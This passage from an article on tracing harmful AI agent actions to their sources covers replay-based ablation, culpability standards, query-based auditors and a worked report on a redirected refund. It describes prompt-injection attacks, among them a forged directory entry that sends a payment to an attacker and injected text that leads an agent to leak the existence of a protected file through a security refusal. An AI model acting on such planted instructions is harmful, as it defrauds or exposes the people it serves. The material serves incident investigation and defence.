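The first attack has a close equivalent for untrusted sources. An attacker could use a false directory entry to instruct the agent to pay them only if it has also read an invoice from a certain honest supplier. If the agent obeys, neutralising the invoice stops the payment, so single-source ablation would correctly show that the invoice was necessary. But listing the invoice simply as a source of the attack would unfairly implicate the supplier.

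The investigator can expose the trick by removing the condition from the directory entry, leaving the attacker's account number in place, and replaying the run with and without the invoice. If the agent pays both times, the invoice mattered only because the entry had made the payment depend on it. In a similar test, Du and Chen restore the insider to its declared normal policy and check whether the innocent agent still appears important.

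Audita also separates causal involvement from culpability. Its verdict has four parts, taken from negligence law: which duties applied to an agent, whether the agent broke them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. An agent is culpable only if it was a cause of the harm and its own recorded conduct broke a duty. Du and Chen prove that an agent that followed its registered duties is never found culpable, whatever the other agents do. The proof assumes that nobody has stolen the keys used to sign messages and that each duty can be checked from an agent's own messages and inputs.

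An agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake that causes harm. Du and Chen prove that, when such mistakes are possible, no standard of this kind can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every harmful error. The verdict also depends on the chosen duties. In one of their tests, changing only the standard of duty reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. A report that finds fault should therefore state the standard it applied.

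For the refund, the evidence about fault would be who could edit each source, who did, and whether they had permission, because a web page has no registered duties.

### When a broad list makes sense

Some systems deliberately flag more than they can prove. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack in which injected text directs an agent to read a protected password file. A security layer refuses, but the refusal reveals that the file exists, and the agent emails this fact to the attacker. A system that tracks only returned data would not flag the email, because no protected data left the file.

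Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), records the refusal and automatically treats the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it. He calls this "a deliberate over-approximation" and accepts that it may flag harmless calls. The monitor has no access to the model's internal reasoning, and it has to decide before the email is sent. When data from several sources is combined, ARM gives the result the trust level of the least trusted source.

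This is a reasonable choice when a false alarm causes only a short delay and a leak cannot be undone. ARM blocked all three attacks in Chinaei's evaluation, while a simpler data-tracking system blocked none. But three attack scenarios are too few to estimate how often ARM would stop legitimate work. An investigator who copied ARM's flags into a report would have to keep the word "possibly", because the fact that an action came after a refusal is not evidence that the refusal caused it.

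The attack also shows that the usual list of sources is incomplete. The security layer wrote the refusal, so the refusal does not count as a tainted source, and an investigator who neutralises only tainted sources will leave it in the context. If a harmful action follows a refusal, the investigator should replay the run with the refusal replaced by a message that reveals nothing about the protected resource.

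### Auditors that must give one answer

Other tools make the opposite error by always returning a single source. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by making the question more specific. In its main example, an agent cancels a flight reservation. The source is a rule about the number of passengers if an auditor asks which policy justified the cancellation, and the user's request if the auditor asks where the reservation number came from.

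The same approach helps with some conjunctions. For the refund, "Why did the agent look in the directory?" leads to A, and "Where did the account number come from?" leads to B. Together, the answers identify both sources and what each contributed. Redundant causes remain a problem. If both pages list the attacker's account, the second question has two correct answers.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues define the task to allow for several sources, but each of the 1,396 questions in their benchmark has exactly one labelled source, and their system returns only one. Three small models rank the steps of a run. If all three put the same step first, the system returns it. Otherwise, another language model chooses from their top candidates. The final answer doesn't show whether the three models disagreed, although disagreement could be a sign that the action had several causes.

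The system found the labelled source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the best large model tested. This is useful for choosing what to replay first, but more than a third of its answers were wrong. The paper also distinguishes this task from causal attribution, since the system traces an action to its basis in the visible history without establishing what the agent would have done otherwise.

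An auditor may name a culprit even when it has the option of naming nobody. Du and Chen simulated accidents in which no agent was responsible and let language models answer "NONE". The models named a culprit in every run, while Audita named none in 300 cases. An investigator who uses a language model to draft conclusions should therefore test it on cases with no responsible source.

### Shares of responsibility

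A report might instead divide responsibility into percentages, as Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) do in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*. They use published lung cancer rates of 0.12% for workers exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone and 4.51% for both. For a worker with both exposures who developed lung cancer, their main rule assigns 51.77% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to background factors.

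Like the shares discussed earlier, these are split equally between A and B both when the two were needed together and when either was enough. The exact number of cancers in each category can't be calculated from the four rates, but with an equal split in both, the unknown number cancels out and the shares can still be calculated. An investigator who can replay all four combinations doesn't need this shortcut, and reporting "50% A, 50% B" would hide whether both were needed or either was enough.

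The shares also depend on the rule for dividing them, as these results for the same worker show:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Larger share for background factors | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Greater weight on workplace exposure | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

The workplace rule assigns asbestos 20% of the responsibility even if smoking alone caused the cancer, because the rule penalises creating a hazard. A court may have good reasons for this, but the figure combines a judgment about fault with a finding about causes.

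The probabilities that each factor was necessary are different quantities and need not add up to 100%. Under the same assumptions as the main rule, the probability is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or about 85%, for smoking and (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51, or about 79%, for asbestos. They add up to 164% because many of these cancers required both exposures. A reader who expects shares would think this total was a mistake, so a report that gives such figures should explain what they measure.

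### A completed report for the refund

Suppose the agent in the refund case had also read two supplier emails, C and D, that an outsider could have forged. The investigator runs 62 replays in each condition. The report might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful action | Payment of a refund to the attacker's account, whatever the amount or reference |
| Tainted sources tested | A (policy page), B (directory entry), C and D (supplier emails) |
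| Starting point | Before the agent read any of the four sources |
| Method | Executed replays in a test environment, with the same model and settings as the original run |
| Placeholders | The same page, entry or email without the refund rule or any account number |
| Rule for survival | The action survives if it occurs in at least half of the replays, a threshold fixed before testing |

| Sources left intact | Payments to the attacker in 62 replays | Survival rate |
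|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 50 | 81% |
| None | 0 | 0% |
| B, C, D (A neutralised) | 12 | 19% |
| A, C, D (B neutralised) | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, D (C neutralised) | 51 | 82% |
| A, B, C (D neutralised) | 49 | 79% |
| A only | 0 | 0% |
| B only | 11 | 18% |
| C only | 0 | 0% |
| D only | 0 | 0% |
| A and B | 48 | 77% |

The set found is A together with B. Neutralising either one brings the survival rate below the threshold. B alone sometimes leads to the payment, because the agent occasionally opens the directory without the policy page.

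The untested combinations are A with C, A with D, B with C, B with D, and C with D. Each pair is part of a larger combination that did not reach the threshold, so the pair could produce the payment only if another source in that combination was preventing it.

The replays showed no detectable effect from C or D, but C could still have contributed up to about 12 percentage points, or D up to about 16.

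The last part of the report separates each source's causal role from the evidence about fault. Fault here depends on whether someone changed a source without the company's permission.

| Source | Causal role | Evidence about fault |
|---|---|---|
| A, policy page | Sent the agent to the directory in most runs | The finance team wrote the rule, and the edit history shows no outside change. No fault found. |
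| B, directory entry | Supplied the attacker's account | Someone replaced the account number two days before the payment without approval. The person's identity is undetermined. |
| C and D, supplier emails | No effect detected | No evidence of forgery |

The repair is to restore the supplier's genuine account in B, keep the policy page, and require a second person to approve changes to account numbers in the directory.
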